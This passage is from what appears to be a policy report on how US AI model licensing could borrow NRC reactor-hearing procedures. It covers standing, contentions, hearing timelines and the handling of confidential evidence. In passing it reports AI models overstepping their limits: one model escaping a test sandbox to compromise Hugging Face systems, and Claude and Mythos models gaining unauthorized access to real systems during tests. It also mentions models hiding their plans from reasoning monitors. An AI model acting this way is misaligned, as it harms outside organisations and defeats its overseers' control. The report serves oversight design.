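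Some companies can point to an injury that has already happened. The Framework (2026), a newsletter on AI policy, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a sandbox meant to contain it during testing and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face can identify the model and the damage. But in court, a past injury doesn't by itself entitle anyone to an order preventing a future one. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a draft House bill would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages. That could help the administrator after a break-in, but she wants to prevent one.

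### Whom could Congress let in?

Congress doesn't have to copy the reactor test, because Article III doesn't bind agencies. But Article III does limit who can later challenge an agency's decision in court. For example, federal law once let any outsider ask the Patent Office to reexamine certain patents. The nonprofit Consumer Watchdog challenged one on human embryonic stem cells, lost, and appealed. In 2014 a federal appeals court dismissed the appeal because the patent had done the group no particular harm. The patent's owner could have appealed if it had lost. If Congress opened AI hearings to everyone, Larkfield could challenge a defeat in court, but many of its opponents could not.

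| Who may ask for a hearing | Can Congress allow it at the agency? | Could they challenge the result in court? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Yes | Only if they face a concrete injury |
| Groups named in the law | Yes | Only if the group or one of its members does |
| States | Yes | Sometimes, for example to protect their own hospitals and networks |
| A public advocate | Yes | Uncertain for a federal official, since courts are wary of the government suing itself |

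Opening hearings to anyone would avoid unfair exclusions, but the office might have to sort through thousands of petitions. The contention test would eliminate most of them, as it does for reactors. A list of named groups would be quicker to apply, but developers and advocates would fight over the list, and it would exclude any group founded after the law passed.

States are strong candidates to intervene because they run hospitals and networks, employ lawyers and answer to voters. Under the NRC's old rules, a state didn't have to prove standing if the reactor was inside its borders. People in all 50 states will use a popular model, so every state could claim a similar right. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over climate change, another harm that everyone shares, partly because rising seas were taking the state's own coastline.

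A right to a hearing might also compensate states if Congress overrides their AI laws. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would do so, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the Great American AI Act, a draft House bill, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but says its override of state laws would make it harmful on balance. With a hearing right, states could at least contest a license, though that is a much smaller power than writing their own safety rules.

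A public advocate would be a government lawyer whose job was to contest weak applications. The advocate wouldn't need to find an injured client, but would depend on the government for funding, perhaps under an administration that wants licenses issued quickly.

The closest equivalent to the 50-mile presumption would depend on what people operate instead of where they live. A board could presume standing for anyone who operates the kind of system that the safety case considers a target. Larkfield built simulated hospitals, so it could hardly argue that real hospitals have no stake. This approach wouldn't work for a danger that threatens everyone alike, such as an engineered pandemic. A state or a public advocate would be a better party in that case.

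### Four contentions

Suppose the board presumes that hospitals have standing. The administrator still needs at least one contention that meets the NRC's six requirements.

Her strongest contention is that Larkfield stopped each simulated break-in too soon, after one hour. She hires a security tester to run similar tasks on Larkfield's previous model, which is already on sale. That model succeeds 5 percent of the time within one hour and 30 percent within ten. Her petition cites the page that sets the one-hour limit, attaches the tester's report, and argues that the test can't give the office reasonable assurance because a patient criminal would keep trying for more than an hour. A board should admit the contention because it is specific, has expert support and disputes something Larkfield wrote.

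She could also point out that some test results are missing. Larkfield plans to sell a version that can work on its own for days, but it has tested only the chat version. If the office's rules require results for every version on sale, she only has to identify the gap. Larkfield could end the dispute by running the missing tests, which is what she wants.

Suppose she argued instead that the office should not license this model because nobody knows how to keep highly capable AI under control. She might be right, but her contention would cite nothing in the application and could be filed against any frontier model. The Long Mott judges criticized contentions of this kind.

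A board would also reject a claim that Larkfield's safeguards are inadequate because a model can hide its plans from anyone reading its written reasoning, even if she attached good research to support it. Larkfield's safety case doesn't rely on reading that reasoning, so she would be attacking a safeguard the company never proposed.

The general claim about control concerns the gravest of the four dangers, but it is one of the claims that fail. She could repair it by finding where Larkfield says the model will accept being shut down and showing that the supporting test is too easy. She would need an expert to do that, and probably data that Larkfield hasn't published.

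### What would the board measure the model against?

The neighbor's flood contention works because the NRC requires reactors to withstand floods, and engineers have established methods for calculating how high the water might rise. Some reactor rules set more exact limits, such as 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit for fuel tubes in an accident, so judges can compare one number with another.

There is no such number for Larkfield 3, because no binding federal standard specifies how often a model may succeed at breaking into a network or how long the test must last. Under "reasonable assurance", a board could accept two successes in 40 or decide that one would be too many. It might also reject the administrator's contention because Larkfield broke no rule. Voluntary testing guidance wouldn't help her much, since the Long Mott petitioners lost a contention partly because they treated guidance as binding.

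A developer's own promises could fill some of the gap. CSIS sees an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks explaining how they will test for and control dangerous abilities. The Great American AI Act would require a public framework from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax. Suppose Larkfield's license required it to follow its framework, in which it had promised to test the model with the time and tools a determined attacker would have. The one-hour limit would then break that promise. But Larkfield writes its own framework, so after losing one hearing it would have a strong reason to make the next version vaguer.

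The office could instead settle common questions once, by rule. The NRC does this when it certifies a standard reactor design. It takes public comments and approves the design in a regulation, and opponents of a later plant normally can't reopen what the regulation settled. The Vogtle and V.C. Summer projects used the same certified design. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a similar approach to an environmental question that came up in every reactor case.

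An AI rule could specify how long simulated break-ins must run, which versions developers must test, and how they must guard against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The administrator could then argue that Larkfield had broken the rule, without having to persuade the judges that one hour was too short. But she could not argue in this case that the rule itself was too weak. The NRC allows exceptions in special circumstances, but a party has to show why the usual rule doesn't fit.

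The comparison with reactors is weaker on how long a rule would last, because a reactor design can remain in use for decades, while a rule on AI tests might be out of date within a year. Andrew Freedman of Fathom warns against "freezing" rules in place in his statement on Capitol Releases. The office could set the method by rule and update the numbers more often, but each update would need public comment and might be challenged in court.

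### The 262 days and the release calendar

Developers often release new models much faster than the Standard track's 262 days.

| Developer | Model | Next model | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | GPT-5.1 (November 12, 2025) | 97 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 (November 12, 2025) | GPT-5.2 (December 11, 2025) | 29 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 (August 5, 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) | 111 |
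| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 5, 2026) | 73 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 25, 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 18, 2025) | 238 |

Some of these releases were modest updates that might not need a new license, but the pace continued in 2026. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release 335 days after GPT-5 came out, so OpenAI's version number went up by 0.1 about every eight weeks.

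If an office had published its notice for GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the board's decision on whether to allow the model would have been due on April 26, 2026. GPT-5 was no longer at the frontier by then. OpenAI had released at least two successors, and that same month Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cyber capabilities Bullock calls "unprecedented".

Even an unsuccessful petition would take a long time. On the Standard track, the board has until day 127 to decide whether to admit the petitioner, and no one gives evidence before then. That is longer than four of the five intervals in the table. The NRC's March 2026 proposal included a shorter schedule, with 30 days to request a hearing, 10 to answer, 7 to reply and 20 for the ruling, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*. That adds up to 67 days, but the administrator would have only 30 of them to find her security tester,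 run the experiment and write the petition.

Part of the hearing could overlap with work the developer does anyway. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and adjustment. A hearing that began when training ended would have delayed that release by less than two months. A company that releases a model every two or three months would find this overlap harder to arrange, and might have several hearings running at once.

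The workload would be large too. If each of the roughly five frontier labs applied four times a year, the office would receive 20 applications, while the NRC expects hearing requests in 15 proceedings a year. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could run the assessments itself, which might be faster than building a private industry of assessors, and more independent.

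### What if the petitioner is a competitor?

A rival could benefit greatly from a petition that delays a launch by four months. The NRC estimated that an average reactor proceeding costs a petitioner about $580,000, which is a small sum for a frontier AI developer.

The NRC excludes companies that object only to competition, because lost sales are not a harm that the Atomic Energy Act was meant to prevent. In 1999 the appeals court in Washington upheld the agency's refusal to give a hearing to Envirocare, a Utah waste company that had objected to licenses for its competitors. An AI office could apply the same test, but it would have to admit a rival that also feared harm to its own computers. Hugging Face, for example, is an AI company that suffered a real injury. A rival could also pay a nonprofit to file the petition, unless the law required petitioners to name their funders.

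Removing the automatic delay would help more. The office could issue the license while a petition was pending, unless the board found that the petitioner had a strong case and that release would do serious harm in the meantime. The NRC already lets some changes to reactor licenses take effect before a hearing ends. The administrator would keep her hearing but lose bargaining power, because Larkfield might be less willing to fix a problem once its model was on sale.

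### Licensing the developer, the training run or the release

All these calculations assume a license for each release. Congress could instead license the developer as a company, or each large training run.

| What the license covers | What a hearing could examine | What a 262-day case would delay |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Security, testing methods and past conduct | A new company's entry, or nothing if an existing developer can keep working |
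| A training run | The size of the run, containment and plans for stopping it | The start of training, unless the developer applies early |
| A release | Test results and safeguards for one model | The use of a finished model |

A developer license would cause the least delay. If it lasted five years, a 262-day hearing would take up about a seventh of that time, and the old license could stay in force during a renewal, as it does for reactors. A developer license would also fit the independent audits of large developers in the July FRONTIER text. But the administrator would have to challenge Larkfield's testing methods in general, perhaps years before the company built the model that worried her. Her injury would look more speculative, and she would have no test results from that model to cite.

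A license for each training run could cover dangers that arise before release. GPT-5.6 Sol was in a test environment when it compromised Hugging Face, and a license that applied only to release would not have governed the test. But judges would have to assess a model that nobody had built yet. As with Fermi 1, the agency might put off its full safety finding until the developer had spent so much that refusal was unlikely.

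A release license would let the board examine the actual model, but delay would cost the most at that stage. The Senate draft that Stan describes would let the government block unsafe models at this point. Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring a full hearing on each developer every few years, and another on a release only if the model crossed a danger level set by rule. The administrator would then get a hearing on Larkfield 3 only if its test results were bad enough, so the choice of tests would matter even more.

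### Hearings after release

If the office held the hearing after release, Larkfield could sell its model without waiting. The administrator's tester could also work with the model itself instead of its predecessor. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it within hours, whereas a utility that has built a reactor can't get its money back.

The government would need the power to act on the hearing's findings. A House bill introduced in July would let it shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). But that power doesn't give outsiders a right to ask for a shutdown. NRC rules treat some enforcement actions as contested proceedings (eCFR, July 2026). Yet in 1983 a federal appeals court let the NRC refuse a hearing to the Massachusetts attorney general, who wanted stricter measures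 at the Pilgrim plant than the agency had ordered. Congress would have to write a different rule to let the administrator argue for a shutdown.

A hearing held after release is poorly suited to two kinds of release. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can keep copies that no ruling can recall. A model that could help someone cause a catastrophe in its first week also needs a hearing, or at least a very careful review, before release.

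### When the model changes during the hearing

In the example of the hearing before release, Larkfield repeats its break-in tests in August with a ten-hour limit. The model succeeds in 9 of 40 networks instead of 2, so the company adds a stronger filter. The administrator has won her point about the time limit before the judges have ruled on it. But she now wants to know whether the new filter works, and her contention doesn't mention the filter.

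Under the NRC's approach, she would have to file a late contention. Orrick explains that the March 2026 proposal would have made this harder after a "Standard Record Closure Date". Pillsbury warned that a fixed date could encourage opponents to file new contentions just before it. A developer could also exploit the date by changing its safeguards just afterward.

This problem would come up more often with AI than with reactors, because developers can change a model's filters, instructions and tools at any time. The case might never end if every change reopened it, but if no change did, the judges could approve a version that Larkfield no longer planned to sell.

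The office could require Larkfield to submit a fixed version of the model and its safeguards, and to report any later change that affected a claim in the safety case. Minor corrections could go ahead without a new hearing, but the office should decide which changes are minor and publish its reasons. At San Onofre the company made that decision itself, and the public had no chance to contest the new steam generators in time. Larkfield's new filter would clearly count as a major change, since the company added it after the model failed a harder test. The administrator should get a chance to have her expert test the filter, even if that delays the decision past November 18.

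## How far would confidential information limit public participation?

Larkfield might refuse to let the administrator's expert examine its new filter, arguing that anyone who learns how the filter works will also learn how to get around it. That could well be true, but Larkfield could also say it to hide a weak filter. The NRC has had to judge such claims for decades, because reactor applications contain trade secrets and details that could help someone attack a plant.

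### Four kinds of secret

A company that wants to keep part of its application out of the public docket has to ask the NRC and explain why in a sworn statement. The NRC can publish even a trade secret if it decides that the public's need to understand its decision outweighs the harm to the company. More often, the dispute is over whether a petitioner may see the material in private. That depends on the kind of secret. The table describes the rules before December 3, 2026.

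| Kind of information | Example | Who may see it | Usual wait after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | How a company makes its reactor fuel | People named in a protective order who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Five or six weeks |
| Other sensitive unclassified information | Drawings that would help someone plan an attack | The same | Five or six weeks |
| Safeguards Information (security details that the Atomic Energy Act protects) | Where a plant posts its guards | People who need it for their case and pass an FBI records check and a background check | Several weeks longer |
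| Classified information | Intelligence about possible attackers | People who need it for their case and hold a federal security clearance | Often months |

The NRC calls the first two kinds "sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information" and handles requests for them the same way. A petitioner had ten days after the hearing notice to request access. She had to show that she probably had standing and that she needed the particular material to write a contention. The staff then had ten days to decide. The neighbor could get drawings of the plant's flood doors by explaining that she couldn't otherwise tell whether water would get in, but she couldn't simply ask for everything the company had blacked out. In February 2026 the NRC (2026) set up this kind of access procedure even for three requests to change the licenses of existing reactors.

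If the staff refuse, she can take the matter to a judge. She can then appeal the judge's ruling to the Commission, which must consider the appeal, according to a brief by Long Mott Energy (2026). The Commission can decline to review most other rulings.

If a neighbor who intervenes in a reactor case gets access to confidential information, a protective order sets the conditions. The licensing board closes any session that would reveal the information and removes it from the published decision. The neighbor's lawyer can attend the closed sessions, but other local residents can't.

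Pillsbury noted that the March 2026 proposal would have changed the disclosure rules. It is unclear whether the final rule changed access to confidential material. If it didn't, the ten-day limit is harsher than it looks, because in that time the petitioner has to read enough of a very long application to know what is missing and why that matters.

### Confidential documents at Long Mott

San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper used this procedure against the Long Mott reactors in Texas. The NRC announced the opportunity for a hearing on June 10, 2025. The group asked for access to the confidential material on June 20, and the staff agreed on June 30. The company did not oppose the request, according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. The panel's chief judge issued a protective order on July 22, and the company handed over the material a week later, 49 days after the notice.

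The NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Protective Order Governing Specific Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information)* (2025) covered 14 figures and an assessment of what would happen if an aircraft hit the plant. It named seven people on Waterkeeper's side who could see them, including the group's lawyer, its founder and its expert Edwin Lyman. Each had to sign a sworn agreement, lock up or encrypt their copies, log them, and never enter the material into an AI tool. Whenever the group filed something confidential, it had 14 days to file a public version, and the company had to approve its redactions. When the case ends, the seven must destroy everything and stop using the information, even "on the basis of memory".

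Waterkeeper filed a contention about the aircraft assessment on August 25. The board rejected it on January 22, 2026, the same day that it admitted part of the group's public challenge to the company's finances. The company hadn't been required to submit an aircraft assessment with this kind of application, so the judges held that a dispute about its quality was outside the case. They had tried to keep confidential information out of the aircraft ruling, but they withheld it while the parties checked for any. In the meantime, the NRC's *Memorandum (Notice Regarding Issuance of Decision on Intervention Petition Supplement)* (2026) gave the public a one-paragraph summary.

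Waterkeeper lost this dispute because of a rule about what an application must contain, not because of secrecy. Its lawyer and expert got the confidential documents in time to use them. But nobody outside the case can easily tell whether they had found a real weakness in the assessment.

Confidentiality had a larger effect on the dispute about money. The board had admitted a question about whether a federal award would cover half the cost of construction. In March 2026 the company stopped relying on future money from the award and pointed instead to a confidential promise of support from its parent, the chemical company Dow. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Amended Protective Order Governing New Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information)* (2026) set up a separate list of people who could see this document. Lyman and the group's founder, who could study drawings that might help an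 attacker, were not on it. (Both sides had agreed to these terms.)

The board heard argument on May 12 in a closed session. The public version of the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2026) shows that Waterkeeper doubted whether a wholly owned subsidiary could enforce a promise against its parent, but the terms of the promise are blanked out. Judging by the NRC's file numbers, this version came out on June 25, the day the board dismissed the contention as moot. The public version of that ruling followed about five weeks later.

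Waterkeeper asked the Commission in July to review the dismissal and other rulings. The NRC issued the construction permit on November 9, according to *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* (Patel, 2026).

The protective orders worked tolerably well for the intervenor but badly for everyone else. A resident who wanted to know whether the company could afford to finish the plant safely had to trust the intervenor's lawyer to ask the right questions.

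### The closed hearing that Diablo Canyon's opponents didn't get

The more sensitive kinds of information can exclude intervenors too. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group near the Diablo Canyon plant in California, challenged the NRC's approval of a used-fuel storage site there. In 2006 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the NRC could not simply refuse to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack.

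The staff then concluded, in a supplement to their environmental review, that even the most severe attack they thought plausible would probably expose the nearest resident to less than 5 rem of radiation, about the yearly limit for a nuclear worker. The group's expert believed that attackers could cause a much larger release. To argue the point, he needed to know which attacks the staff had treated as implausible, but that information was secret.

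The staff provided redacted documents and a list of what they were withholding. The group asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could see the rest after passing security checks. The Commission refused, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal, holding that neither environmental law nor the Atomic Energy Act entitled the group to such a hearing.

The NRC could have held a closed hearing. In 1980 an appeal board held closed hearings on Diablo Canyon's security plan, after representatives of the same group had seen an edited version under a protective order. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the agency must also protect secrets in its proceedings with "minimum impairment" of the parties' procedural rights, but that provision wasn't enough to get the group a closed hearing.

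The refusal had some justification, because the secret material described how someone might attack a store of radioactive fuel, and every additional reader increases the chance of a leak. But the staff's conclusion depended on which attacks they had left out, so the group could dispute the published result but not test the assumption behind it. If Congress wants AI intervenors to have closed hearings, it should require them in the statute rather than leave the choice to the agency.

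### Sorting an AI license file

Larkfield's file would range from material as dangerous as the Diablo Canyon studies to ordinary documents such as a test schedule. The table sorts this material by who could be harmed if it were disclosed and by what the administrator could still contest without seeing it.

| Part of the file | Whom could disclosure harm? | What could she contest without it? |
|---|---|---|
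| Model weights | The firm and the public, since a thief could run the model | Most claims about the model's behavior, if her expert can question the model |
| Training methods | The firm, and perhaps the public if rivals build dangerous models sooner | Test results and filters, but not a safety claim based on how the firm trained the model |
| Security measures | The firm and the public | Whether an independent team tested them, and against what standard |
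| Tests of dangerous capabilities | The public, if they include working attack methods; otherwise almost nobody | The test design and the scores, if the firm publishes those |
| Incident records | Mainly the firm's reputation, once someone has fixed the weakness | Very little, because she wouldn't know what had gone wrong |
| Safety case | Almost nobody, apart from sensitive supporting evidence | Very little, because she would have no argument to dispute |

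The weights need the most protection, but an intervenor seldom needs a copy of them, because an expert learns much more by giving the model tasks than by reading the weights. Larkfield could keep the weights on its own computers and let the administrator's tester use the model from there.

Capability tests are easy to split into public and confidential parts. The administrator's strongest contention, that Larkfield stopped each simulated break-in after one hour, relies on the time limit and the success rate. A criminal learns almost nothing from those. The record of exactly how the model broke into a simulated hospital could help a criminal, but she doesn't need it to argue that an hour was too short.

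Training methods are a harder case. Suppose Larkfield says its model is unlikely to have hidden aims because of how the company trained it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on a similar claim, that the training processes for the models it covers were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced a severe and pervasive flaw that nobody has detected. An expert can't properly assess that claim without knowing what the processes were. A company should be free to keep its training methods secret, but it shouldn't then get full credit for a safety argument that depends on them.

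The same report suggests that a developer can publish the structure of a safety case. Anthropic set out its argument on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend, as eight numbered claims with a section on limitations. An intervenor could cite and dispute one of those claims, as the contention rules require.

Incident records are probably the most useful material a developer could safely release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth after noticing, while gathering transcripts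 to share with an outside evaluator, that the search had missed some. It then searched about 481 million transcripts.

Preparing for an outsider's review turned up something the company had overlooked, which is the effect Judge Cotter claimed for reactor hearings. One example doesn't show how often this happens.

Outside testers can publish incidents too. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed an incident from its tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The administrator could use such figures to argue that Larkfield's containment was too weak, and they would be of little use to a criminal.

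Some records do need to be withheld for a time. If an incident revealed a flaw in widely used software, publishing the details before it was fixed would put other people at risk. Victims may also not want the public to know that someone broke into their systems.

### What reviewers found in the unpublished versions

Anthropic's risk reports are unusually good evidence of how much redaction matters, because outsiders have compared the fuller versions with the public ones. Anthropic has shown the fuller versions to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, since the first report in 2025.

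*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers worked only from the internal report. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the overall conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

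The withheld examples therefore changed the reviewers' view of one safeguard, the monitoring, but not of the total risk. That change could decide a hearing, because a contention has to challenge something specific. An intervenor who had read only the public report might not have challenged the monitoring, or might have challenged it with nothing to cite.

The next review had deeper access to the company but could publish less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most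 informative. METR was free to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public "got the verdict without the evidence". He points to a difference between the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

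The public sentence was accurate, but few readers would have guessed 1.97 from it. This kind of omission is harder to notice than a blacked-out page, where readers can at least see that something is missing.

Confidential access didn't stop METR from criticizing Anthropic. METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

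Anthropic also volunteered some embarrassing facts, including that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had once run without monitoring or restrictions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

But these reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or removed any passage from it, and it did neither. A less confident company might have blocked that review or never invited METR. A licensing office could require the disclosure and choose the reviewers.

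### Security or embarrassment?

Developers have a serious case for secrecy, in some ways stronger than a reactor company's. A leaked drawing might help someone attack one plant, whereas stolen weights would give the thief the whole product, to run anywhere. A small law firm or charity is also easier to hack than a frontier lab. People who disclose confidential information can be punished under a protective order, but the order doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from reading their lawyers' email.

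Secrecy may also protect the public in a way that has no close parallel with reactors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up, disclosing a training method that saves a rival six months would harm the public as well as the developer.

Critics can reply that this reason would justify redacting almost any useful fact about how a company builds its models. Redacting those facts also serves the company's financial interest, so an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. And the company whose safety claims are in question decides what to redact.

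Both arguments can be right about different parts of the same file. The difficulty is choosing who decides which parts stay confidential, and California's current law, SB 53, mostly leaves that to the developer. A developer may redact its published safety documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years.

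Because of these duties, a reader knows that a passage is missing, and the state's attorney general could later compare the redacted and unredacted versions. But nobody has to approve a redaction beforehand, and the law gives the administrator no way to challenge one. She also can't use the state's public records law to read the incident reports that developers send to its emergency office. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of these reports, without names.

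If Congress copied SB 53 into a licensing law, Larkfield could replace the paragraph about its filter with "removed to protect cybersecurity." That reason might be true, but the administrator would have no description of the filter to challenge.

### Experts who promise not to tell

The simplest remedy is to let a few named people see the material if they promise to keep it secret, as was done at Long Mott. If access took as long as it did there, the administrator's tester would get Larkfield's confidential file on April 19, 2027, 49 days after the notice and 11 days before her petition was due. Waterkeeper had nearly four weeks to write its confidential contention. With the same amount of time, she would file hers in mid-May.

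Courts have already tried something similar with an AI company. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* got permission to search the company's training data on machines that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the judge that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased some of the results, apparently by accident. The newspaper could search the data without receiving a copy, but it had to depend on its opponent's equipment, so a licensing office would do better to run the machines itself.

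Choosing the experts would be harder for AI than for reactors. A nuclear critic who will never build a reactor can easily obey an order not to use what she remembers, but an AI researcher may join another developer next year and can't forget a training method. In business disputes, US courts deal with this problem by withholding a company's secrets from lawyers who help a rival make competitive decisions. An AI board could apply the same test to experts and require them to wait before working for a competitor. Some of the best-qualified people would probably refuse those terms.

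The NRC already sets different access requirements for different documents. Waterkeeper's finance consultant, for example, didn't need a background check to read a contract. Larkfield's tester could likewise try the filter under a simple agreement, while anyone examining the defenses protecting the weights would need something closer to a security clearance.

### Lawyers who can't report back

Britain has gone further, using state-vetted lawyers to represent people who can't see the evidence against them. Parliament created these special advocates in 1997, at first for immigration cases involving national security, and extended the system to ordinary civil suits in 2013. The advocate reads the secret material and argues for the excluded person in a closed session. After reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission.

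Special advocates have a mixed record. In 2004 the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that freed a Libyan man whom the government had detained as a suspected terrorist. The judges, who had read transcripts of the closed sessions, thought the case showed that special advocates could secure justice, although the procedure was not ideal. But 57 special advocates told the government in 2011 that such procedures were inherently unfair. They said they couldn't take proper instructions and, in practice, couldn't call their own witnesses to answer the government's experts.

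The first complaint would matter less in an AI hearing. A detainee may be the only person who can say where he was on a certain night, so being unable to ask him is a serious handicap for his lawyer. The administrator has no such knowledge of Larkfield's filter and needs someone who can find its weaknesses.

The second complaint would matter more for the same reason. A vetted lawyer with no technical help might read a hundred pages about the filter without noticing that the testers had tried only requests in English. The advocate would need a vetted expert and money to pay one.

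American surveillance courts use a weaker version, in which outside lawyers with security clearances advise the court but don't represent the person under surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance after hearing from the government alone. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint these lawyers, and it is supposed to do so when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that inappropriate.

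They have won some arguments. In 2018 they told the court that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages were unlawful, partly because agents didn't record which searches concerned Americans. The court largely agreed, a higher court affirmed its ruling on those records the next year, and the FBI changed its procedures.

The court did not appoint such an adviser when the FBI applied to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, in 2016 and 2017. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. An adviser who saw only the applications might have missed many of them, but no one in the courtroom was assigned to look for them. An AI law that relied on such advisers should require the board to appoint one whenever an important safety claim rests on secret evidence, rather than leave the decision to a judge.

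### Summaries, and a judge who reads the page

Under all of these arrangements, the public learns only what the board or the developer includes in a written summary about the confidential information.

British control orders restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that the government must tell a suspect under such an order enough about the case against him to give his lawyers real instructions, even if the details remained secret. A similar rule would suit AI hearings. Suppose Larkfield had to disclose that hired testers spent two days attacking the filter and got past it in 8 of 100 attempts. That wouldn't help a criminal get through. The administrator could argue that two days was too short or that 8 percent was too many, and the people in her town could form their own opinion. It would also be safe to publish that "the filter performed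 satisfactorily in confidential testing", but she couldn't use that statement to make either argument.

METR's statements on redaction are a good model for such summaries. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. Readers therefore know when they are missing something that matters, even though they can't see what it is.

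Somebody still has to check whether the secrecy is justified, and US history has a well-known example of what can happen otherwise. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to produce its accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted that national security was at stake without reading the report. The government later declassified it, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the dead men found it. It said little about the secret equipment but described failures in maintaining the aircraft. (A later court refused to reopen the case, reasoning that details of how the bomber worked might have seemed sensitive at the time.)

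A licensing board is better placed to check a confidentiality claim than the Supreme Court was. Its technical judges can read the disputed page in private and ask the company how a thief could use it. They wouldn't have time to do this for a whole application, but they would only have to read the passages an intervenor had requested.

The judges should also approve the redactions in public filings. The Long Mott order gave that job to the company. That is reasonable for protecting a floor plan, but it is a poor way to decide how much the public learns about a safety dispute.

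A company would have little reason to limit its confidentiality claims if the worst consequence of an excessive claim were having to disclose the document later. By then the administrator might have lost a month of a 262-day case. If the judges found that Larkfield had no good reason to withhold the filter's test results, they could give her another month and delay Larkfield's launch.

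## Which other forms of participation could AI licensing use?

In a contested hearing, private parties dispute one company's file, so a licensing office needs protective orders and vetted lawyers. Regulators have other ways to involve outsiders, some of which require sharing fewer secrets. Congress could use these methods in AI licensing instead of contested hearings or alongside them.

### Comment on the safety standards

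In April 2026 the NRC proposed to let companies support a license application with data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military had already tested. Anyone could comment. The NRC received 136 submissions and announced the final rule less than seven months after the proposal, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The NRC kept the main idea, but in response to the comments it made clear that companies must still meet every requirement and added examples of the data they could use.

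Federal agencies write most of their rules through public notice and comment. The agency has to answer the significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency doesn't.

The NRC also uses a quicker method, the direct final rule, which takes effect unless someone files a "significant adverse" comment. The agency decides which comments qualify. If any do, it is supposed to withdraw the disputed change and answer the objections before trying again. The NRC (2026) found no such comments on a rule it issued in April, so the rule took effect on schedule. It did receive significant adverse comments on a plan to let several of its regulations expire automatically, including one on assessing what an aircraft crash would do to a reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026).

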